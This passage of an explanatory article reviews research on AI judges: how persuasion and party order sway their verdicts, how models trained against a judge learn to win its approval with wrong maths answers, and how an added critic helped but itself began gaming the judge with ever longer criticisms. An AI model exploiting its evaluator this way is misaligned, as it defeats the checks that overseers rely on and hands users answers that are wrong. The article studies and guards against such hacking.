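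Some of this influence is legitimate, because a court should respond to a better argument. These cases also have no known correct verdict. Advocates that had seen a summary of the real legal arguments won slightly more often than copies of themselves that hadn't, so legal content mattered a little. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than AI judges.

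A judge that seems hard to persuade may simply be bad at comparing arguments. Of the judges Suttle and Lillis tested, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least affected by the quality of the advocate. But when they swapped the order of the parties in a subset of trials, its verdict changed 58% of the time, so it was probably close to guessing. The most consistent judge changed its verdict 11% of the time. An evaluator who uses an AI judge to compare two systems should run each comparison in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the verdict changes.

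The researchers also had judges decide without hearing any argument, then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw the case afresh with the argument, and in 55% when the same argument came in conversation as a reply to its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 did not show this difference.

### Training a model against an AI judge

Training gives a model many thousands of chances to learn what a judge gets wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, rewarding them for solutions that a judge model marked correct. The judges had no answer key and gave a yes-or-no verdict without showing any working. One of the stronger judges approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

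The table shows what happened to the smaller model under three of the judges. The figures come from problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Answers approved, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

To measure how far the judge hacking went, Wang compared the judge's false approval rate before training, *F*₀, with its rate late in training, *F*:

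$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

For the 3-billion-parameter judge, *F*₀ was 26.5% and *F* was 86%, so *h* was about 0.81. Training had raised the judge's error rate 81% of the way from its original value to 100%, at which the judge would approve every wrong answer.

In two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance, judge hacking developed sooner when the judge had a larger lead in ability over the model, contrary to the theory that a larger lead delays it. In one comparison, hacking reached the chosen level about 3.5 times sooner. How far the hacking eventually went was more closely related to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69), but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations.

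A judge's size didn't reliably predict its *h* either. Judges with 7–8 billion parameters from three developers ended with *h* between 0.37 and 0.85. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models being trained, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges that are less capable than the system they judge.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder maths problems, with a weaker model, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, and rewarded it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

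With the critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The critic had therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain in accuracy is modest. It probably matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training. The critic also needed a word limit. It was meant to protect the judge, but in early runs without a limit it started hacking the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer criticisms and winning on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also cut short a useful explanation.

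A critic helps only some judges, even without training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. It compared debate with open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own answer unopposed. Adding a critic improved judgements in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

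In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic didn't have this advantage, and the judges often just summarised its claims. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator can easily check both conditions before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worth running.

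### When an AI judge adds protection

An AI judge can be a useful second check if it catches mistakes that people miss. This depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the existing raters, as it would for another human rater. The company can measure the overlap with gold-labelled answers. The judge will also reject some right answers that the raters had approved, so it may not be worth using if it catches few of their mistakes.

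A judge from a different developer may have different weaknesses. Wang gave a Llama model wrong answers that had fooled three Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama model, but answers that had fooled the two larger ones sometimes did. Several copies of the same model are a poorer choice because they tend to make the same mistakes, as Carro and colleagues' panels did. Any judge that reads the assistant's explanation may also be convinced by the same things that convince the raters.

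The company should therefore withhold the explanation and the raters' votes from the AI judge and give it specific facts to check, such as whether the cited rule exists, whether it covers this type of ticket, and whether the railway cancelled the train. The judge should name the rule and quote the relevant words instead of giving a mark out of ten. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation is genuine and the refund is calculated correctly, and an assistant's arguments can't change the result. Staff should review the judge's rejections, because a judge that catches nearly every mistake may also reject a lot of correct work.

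The company also needs to know which judge the developer used in training. Approval from that judge, or from a closely related model, may be very weak evidence that an answer is right. By the end of Wang's experiment, one judge was approving essentially every answer from a model that got 2% of them right.
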